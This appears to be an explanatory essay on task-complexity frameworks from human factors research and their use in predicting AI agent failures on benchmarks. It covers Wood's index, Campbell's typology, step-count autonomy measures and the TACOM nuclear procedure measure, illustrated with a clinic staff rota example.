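# Human task complexity frameworks in the evaluation of AI agents

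## What task complexity means and how AI agents are tested

Task complexity is a term from industrial psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. It refers to the features of a task that make demands on whoever does it. These features are the number of steps, how much information the steps require, how they depend on one another, and how much of this changes during the work. Psychologists were arguing about how to describe tasks in the 1960s, because the choice of task kept changing the results of their experiments. Developers of artificial intelligence now have a related problem. Their systems finish some long assignments and fail some short ones, and it would help to know in advance which ones they will fail.

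### From a staff rota to a benchmark

One ordinary office task is rebuilding the week's rota at a small clinic after a nurse calls in sick for Tuesday to Thursday. Twelve people work there. The manager needs the old rota, the leave calendar and a list of qualifications, since every shift must include someone who can give injections. Contracts limit each person to 40 hours a week. Once the new rota is ready, the manager has to message everyone whose shifts have moved.

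Suppose the manager gives this job to an AI agent, which is a language model combined with a scaffold. The language model is a program that can only take in text and produce more text. The scaffold is the ordinary software around it, which supplies the assignment, carries out the actions the model writes down (open the leave calendar, change a cell, send a message) and adds each result to the text the model receives next. This loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or steps. A model's score always reflects the scaffold as well as the model. For example, a scaffold that cuts long files short can prevent even a capable model from reading half the leave calendar.

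A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To turn the rota into a benchmark task, a test author would freeze the files in a starting state, write the instruction, and write a program that checks that the final rota has a qualified person on every shift, nobody above 40 hours, and nobody at work during approved leave. If an agent passes in 6 of 10 attempts, its success rate on the task is 60 per cent. Developers usually advertise the average success rate over all tasks. This average is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at the next task, since two agents can each solve 60 tasks out of 100 and have only 20 of them in common.

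In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) trace how benchmarks moved from narrow jobs such as image classification, through broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, to agents that act in an environment, for instance by fixing software faults. They argue that benchmark authors have mostly varied difficulty by changing the task itself, requiring more knowledge, more reasoning, more steps or longer texts, while the workplace around the task stays the same. At the clinic, a colleague may refuse the extra shift, an email may contradict the leave calendar, and only the head nurse may approve overtime. In many benchmarks, by contrast, the agent can find all the information, has permission to do whatever it needs, and is the only one changing anything. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, Barres and colleagues found that 118, or 23 per cent, claimed to cover at least one of six organisational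 conditions, such as divided authority or scattered information. A benchmark can claim to cover a condition without reporting a separate result for it. Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and tests, so they have some interest in demand for new benchmarks.

### Complexity and difficulty

When people call a staff rota "hard", they may mean that it is complex or that it is difficult. Complexity is a property of the task, whoever does it. For this rota, it comes from the twelve people, three files and 40-hour cap. Difficulty also depends on who does the task, and is how likely a given population of people or agents is to fail. A manager who has done the rota every week for ten years and a temp on their first morning face the same complexity, but the rota is more difficult for the temp, who fails more often.

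*Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research* (Hackman, 1968), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 1969, makes an early argument for keeping the two apart. It sorts the existing ways of describing a task into four groups.

| Way of describing a task | What it records | On the rota |
|---|---|---|
| Task as such ("task qua task") | The materials and instructions | Twelve names, three files, a 40-hour cap |
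| Behaviour requirement | What anyone must do to succeed | Look up leave, match qualifications, total the hours |
| Behaviour description | What people in fact do | Most managers phone two colleagues first |
| Ability requirement | What traits success takes | Care with detail, arithmetic, knowledge of contracts |

Hackman reasoned that researchers studying how tasks affect behaviour must describe the tasks by something other than that behaviour. Describing a task by what people do when performing it breaks this rule. He considered describing it by the abilities it requires only slightly better, because abilities belong to the performer. Hackman kept the other two approaches, which describe a task by its physical features or by the behaviour it requires. Critics had already objected that physical features are only distantly related to behaviour and that the list of features one might count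 is nearly endless. Hackman conceded the difficulty and replied, weakly, that nobody had yet shown the job to be impossible. The objection still applies to AI agents, because one can count the files, words, rules or commands in a task, but nothing in the task determines which count matters.

The warning about circularity also applies to tests of AI agents. If a test author rates a task as hard because agents fail it, that rating cannot explain why they fail. The time people need for the rota, however, can be used to predict agents' failures without circularity, because it is measured on people rather than agents. Evidence is still needed to show whether the things that slow people down also make agents fail.

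Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017), in *Beyond Psychometrics*, found the same circular reasoning in research on problem solving, where difficult tasks are assumed to be complex and their complexity is defined by their difficulty. Their example is a puzzle in which people experiment with a simulated system of three inputs and three outputs to work out which inputs drive which outputs. In earlier studies, people learned the system fairly well when it was presented as a "machine" with dials A, B and C. They did worse when the same system was presented as a "cherry tree" with light, water and temperature, apparently because they had to unlearn beliefs about cherry trees. After an experiment with 240 students, Beckmann and colleagues concluded that familiar labels make it more complex to start from a blank slate, since the solver has to suppress prior assumptions. This stretches the meaning of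 "complex", because the beliefs belong to the student, and someone who had never heard of cherry trees would have nothing to suppress. If complexity is to stay a property of the task, the effect should be classed as difficulty, and two tasks with the same counts of parts, such as inputs and outputs, can have quite different failure rates.

Hackman distinguished tasks that are hard to do from tasks that are hard to succeed at. Writing individual messages to eleven colleagues is tedious but nearly impossible to get wrong. Guessing whether a sick nurse will be back on Friday takes no effort, but the guess may well be wrong. Success rates measure only how hard a task is to succeed at.

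The task as written can differ from the task as the performer understands it. Hackman called the step between them redefinition. People interpret an assignment in light of their needs, past experience and understanding of it, then form a hypothesis about what to do, try it, judge the result and perhaps try again. This is why researchers separate objective complexity, which they can count from the task materials, from experienced complexity, which they usually measure by asking people for a rating. Douglas Maynard and Milton Hakel (1997) measured both on a managerial scheduling task similar to the rota and found that the two were related but contributed differently to performance. An agent can also misread an assignment, for example by covering Tuesday and forgetting the other two days. It can produce a complexity rating on request, and researchers can test whether that rating predicts results,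 but they shouldn't assume it reflects an experience like a manager's.

### Where complexity comes from

*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) is the best-known attempt to break objective complexity into parts. It describes a task by its products, the acts it requires and the information cues those acts use. Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and cues, such as looking up a colleague's leave or reading the hours cap. Coordinative complexity is the number and form of the dependencies among the acts. For example, the messages can't be sent until the rota is final. Dynamic complexity is how much the acts, cues and dependencies change during the work, as when a second nurse calls in sick with the rota half done.

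Wood counted the parts of the work, but Donald J. Campbell (1988), in *Task Complexity: A Review and Analysis*, looked at how the possible ways of doing a task relate to the results someone wants. Campbell identified four features that make a task more complex, where a feature counts if it increases the amount of information the performer must handle, the variety of that information, or the rate at which it changes.

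The first is having several possible paths to the result. The manager could move one nurse from Monday, split the missing shifts between two part-timers, or call an agency, and each option needs looking into. According to Campbell, extra paths add complexity only when some of them don't lead to the goal or when the performer has to find the most efficient one; otherwise, they make the task simpler.

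A task also grows more complex when it has several desired outcomes. The manager wants every shift covered, little overtime and a fair spread of late shifts, and has to check each of these separately. The task is harder still when the outcomes conflict, which is Campbell's third source of complexity. The two part-timers who worked late all last month may be the cheapest cover, so saving money would make the spread of late shifts less fair. Checking can't resolve this conflict, so the manager has to decide how much of one outcome to give up for the other.

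The last source of complexity is uncertainty about whether a path will lead to its outcome. The part-timer may not accept the Wednesday shift, so a manager can choose sensibly and still end the day with a gap in the rota.

Each of the four sources can be present or absent, which gives sixteen combinations, and Campbell grouped these into five types. A simple task has none of the four sources. In a problem task the performer looks for a path to one clear result, in a decision task the performer chooses among options that serve several outcomes, and in a judgement task the performer weighs conflicting or uncertain information. Fuzzy tasks combine many paths with many outcomes. The rota at the clinic is a fuzzy task. The benchmark version is closer to a problem task, because it includes no colleague who might refuse, and its grading program ignores fairness and checks only three conditions that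 a valid rota can meet together. The agent could receive the same instruction, word for word, in both settings. Campbell did not provide a scale, so researchers cannot use the typology to determine whether one sharp conflict outweighs five extra paths.

By 2012 there were so many definitions of complexity that Peng Liu and Zhizhong Li set out to organize them in another review titled *Task Complexity*. They found three families of definitions, based on the structure of the task, the mental and other resources it uses up, or the interaction between task and performer. They then grouped the factors that earlier studies had treated as contributing to complexity under ten dimensions: size, variety, ambiguity, relationship, variability, unreliability, novelty, incongruity, action complexity and temporal demand. Much of Wood's and Campbell's work reappears under other names, with Wood's dependencies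 under relationship and Campbell's conflicts roughly under incongruity. The clearest additions are time pressure and misleading information, such as a leave calendar that nobody has updated. Novelty fits awkwardly in what was meant to be a description of the task, because whether a procedure is new depends on who performs it.

### How to judge a predictor

Researchers can try to predict whether an AI agent will fail a task from the number of steps involved, a difficulty label such as "easy" or "hard" from the benchmark's author, or the time a skilled person needs. To compare these predictors, they need to measure how difficult the tasks turned out to be and how well each predictor matched that difficulty.

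Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, supplies the measure of difficulty. Its simplest version has one parameter per task:

P = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here P is the probability that an agent succeeds, θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. An agent with θ = 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a task with β = 0 and a 12 per cent chance on one with β = 3. Researchers cannot observe θ or β directly, so they use a program to find the values that make the recorded passes and failures of many agents on many tasks most probable. This lets them compare tasks even when strong agents attempted some and weak agents attempted others.

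The model assumes, though, that all agents find the tasks difficult in the same order. If one agent is good at rotas and bad at spreadsheets and another is the reverse, a single β per task cannot represent that difference. β also doesn't explain why a task is difficult. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* makes this point about intelligence tests, where ranking items by how many people solve them reveals little about what makes the items difficult. A task that no agent has tried has no β until someone estimates one from the task's features.

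The usual measure of a predictor for single attempts is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a random successful attempt a higher score than a random failed one. Suppose a predictor gave scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two attempts that succeeded, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to three that failed. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is more useful than accuracy when most attempts have the same result. If agents pass 90 per cent of the time, a rule that always predicts success is right 90 per cent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. However, when a test pools strong and weak agents, a predictor can get a high AUC just by scoring strong agents higher, with no information about the tasks.

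Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) compares a predicted ordering of tasks with the observed one, on a scale from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. If a predictor ranks five tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the observed ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, rho is 0.8. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial work, provides a small real example. Its three tasks scored 3, 9 and 31 on Wood's measure, and people in a pilot took a median of 91, 184 and 357 seconds to do them. The orders agree, so rho is 1. This is weak evidence that the measure predicts time, because three tasks have only six possible orders and a random guess would be right one time in six. The times also don't show whether people failed more often on the slower tasks.

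A predictor can look more accurate than it is because the sample is small or because it was tested on the data used to fit it. A formula with ten adjustable weights can usually reproduce the results of ten tasks exactly and still be useless on an eleventh. Researchers therefore set some tasks aside, fit the predictor on the rest and score it only on the tasks they set aside. Even this can overstate its accuracy, since tasks from one benchmark share authors, format and grader. For example, if a coding benchmark has longer instructions for the tasks its writers found tricky, instruction length will predict failure on the remaining tasks of that benchmark but may not predict failure on rota tasks. The stricter test uses a held-out benchmark, one whose results were not used to fit the predictor.

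Applying measures of human task complexity to AI agents raises two questions. The first is whether the measures predict which tasks agents will fail better than the difficulty labels assigned by benchmark authors. A direct test would compare both predictors on the same runs by the same agents, using tasks that were not used to develop either one. The second is whether the measures still work when the parts of a task change and affect one another during the work, as when the second nurse at the clinic calls in sick. The industrial study cannot answer this question because its designers froze the data during each task and set dynamic complexity to zero.

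## Wood's index of task complexity applied to agent tasks

To score a task with Wood's model, an analyst has to know what counts as one act or one information cue. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020), which uses the model to describe one person remotely guiding another through a physical job, closely restates Wood's definitions. A product is something the work creates, an act is a pattern of behaviour with an identifiable purpose, and an information cue is a fact about the things at hand that the performer can use to make a judgement.

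### From counts to a score

Component complexity adds up the cues that the acts require:

TC1 = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here n is the number of distinct acts and wᵢ is the number of cues that act i needs. Only distinct acts count, so sending eleven messages about the new rota adds no more than sending one.

Coordinative complexity adds up the dependencies between acts:

TC2 = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where rᵢ is the number of other acts whose results act i has to wait for. For dynamic complexity, the analyst takes both counts again at each stage of the work and adds up the changes, whether they are increases or decreases:

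TC3 = Σ ( |TC1(t+1) − TC1(t)| + |TC2(t+1) − TC2(t)| )

where t numbers the stages. A weighted sum gives the total:

TC = α·TC1 + β·TC2 + γ·TC3

Suppose the clinic's manager only has to cover the Wednesday shift. Finding out who is free takes two cues, the old rota and the leave calendar. Choosing among the free colleagues takes three: their qualifications, the hours they have already worked and the 40-hour cap. Messaging the chosen colleague takes one, the start time, so TC1 is 6. The choice depends on the list of free colleagues, and the message depends on the choice, so TC2 is 2. With α = 1 and β = 2, the weights that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* attributes to Wood, the task scores 6 + 2 × 2 = 10. If a second nurse then calls in sick and the task grows to nine cues and four dependencies, TC3 is (9 − 6) + (4 − 2) = 5.

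The weights express a judgement about how many extra cues are as demanding as one extra dependency. With β = 2, one extra dependency counts as much as two extra cues, and whether that ratio is right can't be checked from the counts. The formula for TC3 has a more specific weakness, because it registers only changes in the number of cues and dependencies. If a colleague's day off moves from Thursday to Wednesday, the manager may have to throw away the half-finished rota and start again, but TC3 is zero because those numbers haven't changed.

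Later authors disagree on whether the number of steps in a task belongs to component or coordinative complexity. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, used Wood's model to code the decision tasks in 127 articles about people working with AI advice. They equate component complexity with the number of pieces of information and coordinative complexity with the number of steps. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), which uses the model to decide how people and AI systems should share a job, counts steps under component complexity and the relationships between them under coordinative complexity. The second reading fits the formulas better, since adding an act that doesn't depend on any other leaves coordinative complexity (TC2) unchanged. A reader who sees "high coordinative complexity" in a paper therefore has to check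 which definition it uses.

### Three factory tasks

The study of industrial decision support illustrates the index well because it includes both the task prompts and the counts. In it, 134 people with management roles in manufacturing and related industries worked with data from a simulated factory. Some explored it on a dashboard, and the others questioned a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could look up the same records.

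In task 1, participants had to find the day in May on which the factory consumed the most. In task 2, they had to compare how long the cutting machines sat idle and how much energy they used while idle, then pick the best and second-best machine for an automatic power-down feature. In task 3, they had to send three specialist crews to three machines, using a list of indicators for each crew, without choosing two machines from the same family.

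| | Acts | Different cues | TC1 | TC2 | Total (TC1 + 2 × TC2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Task 3 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 6 | 31 |

TC1 is larger than the number of different cues in tasks 2 and 3, apparently because the study counts a cue once for each act that needs it. Counting each cue once for the whole task would give totals of 3, 6 and 28.

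The totals depend just as much on where one act ends and the next begins. Task 1 is a single act here, but it could as easily be three: open the figures for May, read the daily totals, and pick the highest. Each act could use one of the three cues, so TC1 would stay at 3. The two new dependencies would raise the total from 3 to 7, although the work would be the same. Splitting every act in the three tasks into a chain of three in this way gives totals of 7, 17 and 51. The tasks still rank in the same order, but task 3 now scores about seven times as high as task 1, down from ten times.

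The choice of unit for cues can distort scores more. The study counts three cues in task 1, so it cannot be treating each day's consumption as a separate cue. May has 31 days, so an analyst who did that would give task 1 a score of at least 31, the published score of task 3. The same analyst would also have to rescore task 3, presumably far higher. Comparisons are therefore only safe between tasks scored by the same rules. Salimzadeh and colleagues concede that identifying cues and steps can be subjective, and they worked through 30 articles before settling on their own rules.

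Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, also measure complexity by the number of cues someone must process, but they place it in a framework of person, task and situation. The situation matters in task 1. A dashboard with a bar chart shows the highest day at a glance, while an agent whose tool returns one day at a time must make 31 requests and keep track of the answers.

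Wood's index doesn't count some of the work in a task, such as deciding which information matters. The prompt for task 3 lists fourteen different indicators to check. If people had to identify those indicators themselves, the task would get much the same score because the decision would need the same cues, but few managers would call it the same task. Agents often get assignments that don't specify what to check.

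In the main experiment, performance worsened as the index rose. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 on task 1, 0.85 on task 2 and 0.49 on task 3. Average time rose from 100 to 194 to 359 seconds, and people reported a higher mental workload with each task. Between tasks 2 and 3, each additional point on the index lowered accuracy about twice as much as between tasks 1 and 2, but added about half as much time. The study's explanation is that people first handle complexity by working longer and start making mistakes when that is no longer enough. This seems plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

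They also cannot test the weights, because task 3 has more cues and more dependencies than task 2, which has more of both than task 1, so any positive weights put the tasks in the same order. Everyone also did the tasks in that order, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the trend.

Task 1 has one right answer, but the answers to tasks 2 and 3 depend on how one weighs several indicators, and by the study's own account, its scoring rules may have marked down other reasonable answers. A manager who cares more about downtime than about alarms could send the maintenance crew to a different machine and lose points for it. Campbell counted this kind of conflict between desired outcomes as a source of complexity, but Wood's formulas leave it out. Some of the drop in accuracy on task 3 may come from this conflict rather than from the task's 16 cues.

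An earlier, smaller study by the same team, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), used two different tasks that score 3 and two that score 9. Testing whether equal scores mean equal difficulty requires this kind of design, but the study had only 20 participants, 18 of them from computer science.

In both studies, people performed the tasks with a tool. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.47 among the chatbot's users and from 0.86 to 0.50 among the dashboard's users, so the decline was not specific to either interface. The larger study does not report how often the chatbot would have solved the tasks alone. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted at least part of a task prompt straight into the chat. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average, with no significant difference in accuracy. For these users,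 one act of copying replaced much of the searching and comparing in the official count, which shows how a tool can change the acts a task requires.

### Counting steps in agent runs

Counting by hand is feasible for three tasks but not for the tens of thousands in agent benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) automated part of the counting. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks to find out which kinds of human work the tasks represent and how complex a task an agent can complete without help.

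Wang and colleagues classified benchmark tasks by work domain and skill using O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. They arranged it into two trees. The domain tree divides 23 job families, such as legal work, into occupations and their tasks. The skill tree has 41 activities at its finest level, such as getting information. Because many benchmarks consist of near-identical tasks, they took a sample of 10,288 tasks and had a language model assign each one to branches of both trees. Human annotators agreed with the model's assignments about 90 per cent of the time.

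The benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain tree (56.5 per cent) and 35 of the 41 skills in the skill tree (85.4 per cent). A single task is enough to count a family as covered, so these figures make the coverage look broader than it is. Most tasks fall in the computer and mathematical family, which has 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3 per cent, although by the same analysis 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital. Any link that researchers find between complexity and failure in these benchmarks will therefore mostly reflect programming tasks, with little influence from management tasks such as drawing up staff rotas.

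Wang and colleagues measured complexity from trajectories, the records of the small actions, such as clicks, that agents took during their attempts. An automatic procedure groups these actions into steps that each have a goal, then groups those steps into larger ones. In their example, several clicks in a slide editor become the step "adjust title fonts and sizes", several others become a switch between colour themes, and both steps belong to the larger step "edit layout and theme". Every step, small or large, counts as a task, and its complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. If "edit layout and theme" contains only those two steps, its complexity is 2.

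The success rate at complexity k is the share of tasks with k steps that the agent completed:

SR(k) = successful tasks with k steps / all tasks with k steps

Autonomy is the highest complexity at which the agent still reaches a success rate H that the user has chosen:

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

If an agent gets each small step right 95 per cent of the time, makes errors independently and never recovers from one, its success rate over k steps is 0.95 to the power of k. That is 81 per cent for four steps, 77 per cent for five and 49 per cent for fourteen. For a user who wants a success rate of at least 80 per cent, this agent has an autonomy of 4.

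Real success curves may not fall so smoothly, and the definition can then mislead. If an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of three-step tasks and 85 per cent of four-step tasks, its autonomy at H = 80 per cent is 4, even though it misses the threshold on three-step tasks. If the collection has only one fourteen-step task and the agent happens to solve it, the formula gives an autonomy of 14. Wang and colleagues say that the success rate should exceed the threshold with statistical confidence, which would rule out the second case, but the formula doesn't include this requirement.

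They report that success in software engineering, one of the areas where agents do best, drops sharply as the number of steps grows. Most other domains have few or no tasks with more than six steps, so their curves end early. The pattern also varies by skill. Agents struggle to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on the simpler tasks. A count of steps cannot explain this, because it counts asking a colleague for a document the same as changing a font.

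Wang and colleagues use autonomy to advise users. If "implement a reinforcement learning algorithm" is above the agent's limit, the user should split it into smaller jobs, such as writing one loop of the program. Splitting alone doesn't help the imaginary agent above. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each of fourteen steps, it has a 49 per cent chance of completing them all, whether the user assigns them in one piece or in seven. Splitting helps when someone checks each piece before the next begins. That person also takes over the work of fitting the pieces together, which in Wood's terms moves some of the coordinative complexity from the agent to the user.

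### Does the step count measure the task?

Wang and colleagues cite Wood for their definition of complexity and say they measure mainly the component part. They measure only half of that part, because Wood's TC1 adds up cues while their method counts steps. By the number of acts alone, the three factory tasks would score 1, 2 and 5. A step that requires reading one number would score the same as one that requires weighing sixteen.

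The stated reason for leaving out coordinative and dynamic complexity is that both are hard to estimate reliably from a benchmark's task descriptions. That is true, but the step counts come from trajectories, which also contain some evidence of dependencies and change. A trajectory often shows when one step uses a file that an earlier step created, or when a page changes between two visits. This evidence would have needed careful handling, because an agent that checks the leave calendar before the qualifications list shows only that this order works, not that the task requires it.

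The omission matters because people have long expected these parts to cause trouble for machines. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* cites evidence that automated systems are brittle when situations change or when parts of the work depend heavily on one another. That evidence dates from 2009, long before agents based on language models, and the step counts of Wang and colleagues cannot be used to confirm or refute it.

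Wang and colleagues checked whether the levels are in the right order. They took pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, such as five steps and six, and asked a language model to judge from the descriptions alone which was more complex. "More complex" here means that a person planning the task in their head would expect it to take more steps. The model chose the task with more steps in 82.6 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. This supports the claim that a task's step count resembles the length one would expect from its description. The check does not measure difficulty, and the judge was another model, not a person. Wang and colleagues also infer that tasks on the same level are about equally complex, which doesn't follow, because six-step tasks could be more complex than five-step tasks on average and still differ widely among themselves.

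A more serious problem is that the step count and the outcome come from the same attempt. Suppose an agent needs a colleague's phone number. If it looks in the right file, the task takes two steps and succeeds. If it searches the wrong file, then the email archive, then the calendar, and gives up, the same task takes five or six steps and fails. With enough cases like this, the success rate would fall as the step count rises even if the tasks were equally complex. Agents that give up early would produce short failures, which would bias the result the other way. The size of either effect cannot be determined from the curve.

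The examples Wang and colleagues give for each level suggest that the worry is justified. They place writing functions to load and prepare three datasets at level 4, and an attempt to find the instructions for adapting a certain model in its README file, the short guide that comes with a piece of software, at level 8. Most programmers would expect the second job to take a minute or two. It probably reached level 8 because the agent looked in many places, and the agent may not have found anything, since the example is described as an "attempt".

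This is the circularity that Hackman warned of. Wang and colleagues cite Hackman to argue against using human completion time, which they say mixes the demands of the task with the abilities of the people timed. Their own measure, however, mixes in the abilities of the agent. It removes some of the noise by counting twenty clicks that serve one purpose as a single step, but it still counts a detour to the wrong file, because the detour has its own purpose. Human completion times avoid the circularity because they don't depend on the agent being evaluated.

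Researchers could fix this fairly simply by counting the steps in a human demonstration or in another agent's successful run, then using that count to predict how the remaining agents do. Wang and colleagues already suggest using human demonstrations to set intermediate checkpoints. Some of the benchmarks they collected, including GAIA and Terminal-Bench, also have difficulty labels assigned by their creators, so the same data could show whether the step count or the label predicts failure better, a comparison Wang and colleagues did not make.

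### Scoring a task from its text

Another way to avoid this circularity is to score a task before anyone attempts it. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had language models write simple, moderate and complex business decision scenarios. They then used a fixed program to score the 4,238 scenarios that passed their checks. The program was based on four frameworks: Wood's, Campbell's, Liu and Li's ten dimensions, and John Sweller's element interactivity, which concerns how many elements a person has to consider at the same time.

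Their version of Wood's index differs a good deal from the one in the factory study. A scenario gets half a point for each distinct act, up to ten acts, and one point for each cue per act, up to five. It also gets 1, 3 or 5 points for coordinative complexity and 0, 2 or 4 for dynamic complexity, depending on the category it falls into. If the dependencies in the three factory tasks are classed as low, interdependent and networked, the tasks score 4.5, 7.5 and 11.3 on this scale. Task 3 is then two and a half times as complex as task 1, whereas the factory study rated it ten times as complex. The caps would seriously limit the index's use for agents, whose assignments can run to hundreds of acts, because acts beyond the tenth add no points.

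The frameworks largely agree. The Wood score correlates at 0.64 with the Campbell score and at 0.83 with the Liu and Li score, but only at 0.30 with element interactivity. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program computes all four scores from the same description and several of them count similar things. Wood's part has little influence on the combined score. It accounts for 8 per cent of the variation between scenarios, against 48 per cent for Liu and Li's part, because the scales have different ranges.

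Doleh and colleagues put more weight on the finding that the combined score recovers each scenario's intended level. Simple scenarios average 16.5, moderate ones 30.0 and complex ones 43.5. But they had chosen the point values in a pilot so that scores would spread well across the three levels, and their checks rejected some scenarios because the score was too low or did not match the intended level. Both choices help separate the groups. Five language models acting as judges also gave nearly identical ratings to 44 scenarios, which shows that the ratings are repeatable but not that they are right.

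The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such scores is that the combined score has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of words in the scenario. The correlation is still 0.86 after allowing for the intended level. Doleh and colleagues trace this mainly to the Liu and Li part and argue that some of it is natural, since a scenario with more acts and more options takes more words to describe. That is fair, but if agents failed more often on long scenarios, a word count would be a much simpler way to predict this, and almost as accurate as the four frameworks together. Doleh and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with human errors, decision times or expert ratings, let alone with agent failures.

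Separating the effects of complexity and length would require pairs of scenarios. For example, two versions of a rota task could have the same twelve acts, the same cues and the same number of words. The manager could do the acts in any order in the first version, but each act in the second would need the result of the one before. If agents failed the second version more often, the difference would have to come from the dependencies between acts.

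## A complexity measure tested on nuclear control room operators

Emergency procedures in nuclear power plants are a good test for scores computed from a task's text. The text is the same for every crew, and crews rehearse it in simulators, where researchers can time them. Most of it consists of IF-THEN instructions, such as stopping certain pumps if the pressure falls below a stated value. Park (2009), in *The Complexity of Proceduralized Tasks*, recalls that many people doubted the subject was worth a doctorate because they saw nothing difficult in following simple written rules. The research led to TACOM ("task complexity"), a measure that Jinkyun Park developed with colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

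### Turning a procedure into a number

TACOM has five sub-measures. Park scores them for a task in which operators raise the flow of water into the reactor's cooling system. The written task has five actions.

| Sub-measure | What it reflects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Readings and controls the operator has to use | 3.640 |
| Logic | Branches and irregular order among the actions | 2.000 |
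| Actions | Number of different actions | 3.000 |
| Knowledge | How much of the plant the operator must understand | 4.564 |
| Decisions | How much the operator must decide without a clear rule | 4.736 |

All five scores come from graph entropy, a technique borrowed from research on the complexity of software. The analyst draws the procedure as a graph, with a point for each action and an arrow to each action that can follow it. The next step is to sort the points into groups of similar points and calculate

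H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of points in group i. Entropy is zero if all the points belong to one group, and it rises as they split into more groups.

Here is a made-up procedure with five steps:

1. Read the tank's water level. If it is above 70 per cent, go to step 2; otherwise go to step 5.
2. Close the inlet valve.
3. Check whether the level is falling. If it is, go to step 5; otherwise go to step 4.
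4. Open the bypass valve.
5. Log the level.

For the logic score, points belong together if they have the same number of arrows coming in and going out. Steps 2 and 4 each have one of both, and every other step is unique, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.4 × log₂ 2.5 + 3 × 0.2 × log₂ 5, or about 1.92. For the actions score, points belong together if they have the same neighbours. No two steps do, so there are five groups of one, and the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32. If the same five steps ran in a straight line, the actions score would still be 2.32, but the logic score would fall to 1.37. (Park's own graphs also have points for starting a step and moving to the next, which this example leaves out.)

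The other three sub-measures use the same calculation on different graphs. The information graph has a point for each reading or control. More demanding actions add extra points to the knowledge and decision graphs. For example, comparing a reading with a stated limit is at the lowest of four decision levels, judging a trend is one level higher, and choosing between two acceptable actions is at the top. *Significant Complexity Factors*, a chapter of Park's book, illustrates the knowledge sub-measure with two versions of the same instruction. "Open all bypass valves" is shorter than naming each valve, but the operator has to know how many there are, so shortening a procedure can make it more demanding.

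Because entropy is logarithmic, doubling the number of distinct steps adds only about one point to the score. A procedure with 640 distinct steps would have an actions score of 9.32, just seven points above the five-step example. In another example, two steps score 2.81 each for actions but only 3.67 together, rather than 5.62. Park attributes the shortfall to actions that the steps share, but most of it comes from the logarithm. The combined graph has 14 nodes, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 14, or 3.81, even if nothing repeats. The shared actions account for only about 0.14 of the 1.95-point shortfall.

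Park combines the sub-measures in two stages. The first produces three numbers, for size (TS), structure (TR) and uncertainty (TU). Size is a weighted average in which the information score counts for 71.6 per cent and the actions score for the rest. In structure, the logic score counts for 89.1 per cent and the knowledge score for the rest. Uncertainty is simply the decisions score. The second stage gives the total:

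TACOM = √(0.621·TS² + 0.239·TR² + 0.140·TU²)

For the water-flow task, TS is 3.458, TR is 2.279 and TU is 4.736, which gives a total of 3.436. After weighting, information and actions together account for 63 per cent of the sum under the square root, and decisions for only 27 per cent. Park still identifies decisions as the main contributor because their unweighted score is the highest of the five.

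### Completion times, workload and errors

Park and colleagues recorded 112 retraining sessions by 24 crews in a full-scale simulator and chose the weights that brought the scores closest to the average completion times for 91 tasks. The resulting scores explain about 84 per cent of the variation in those times, but the weights were fitted to the same data. An earlier version without fitted weights is a fairer test of the measure. In *A study on the development of a novel task complexity measure* (2005), Park and Jung gave all five sub-measures equal weight, and the scores still explained 77.5 per cent of the variation across 38 tasks. The scores are much less reliable for individual tasks. Three of the 38 had the same score, 1.865, but average times of 22, 65 and 130 seconds.

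A second plant provided a stricter test, because its crews had played no part in setting the weights. Park and Jung (2008), in *A study on the validity of a task complexity measure*, compared the two plants on simulated ruptures of a steam generator tube, a leak that can release radioactive material. Six crews at the second plant performed nine tasks, and the tasks' TACOM scores and average times had a rank correlation of 0.85. TACOM was good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but an analyst using the first plant's times would have expected the second plant's crews to be much slower than they were. A task scoring 5.44 took these crews 97 seconds on average, while one scoring 5.39 had taken crews at the first plant 507 seconds.

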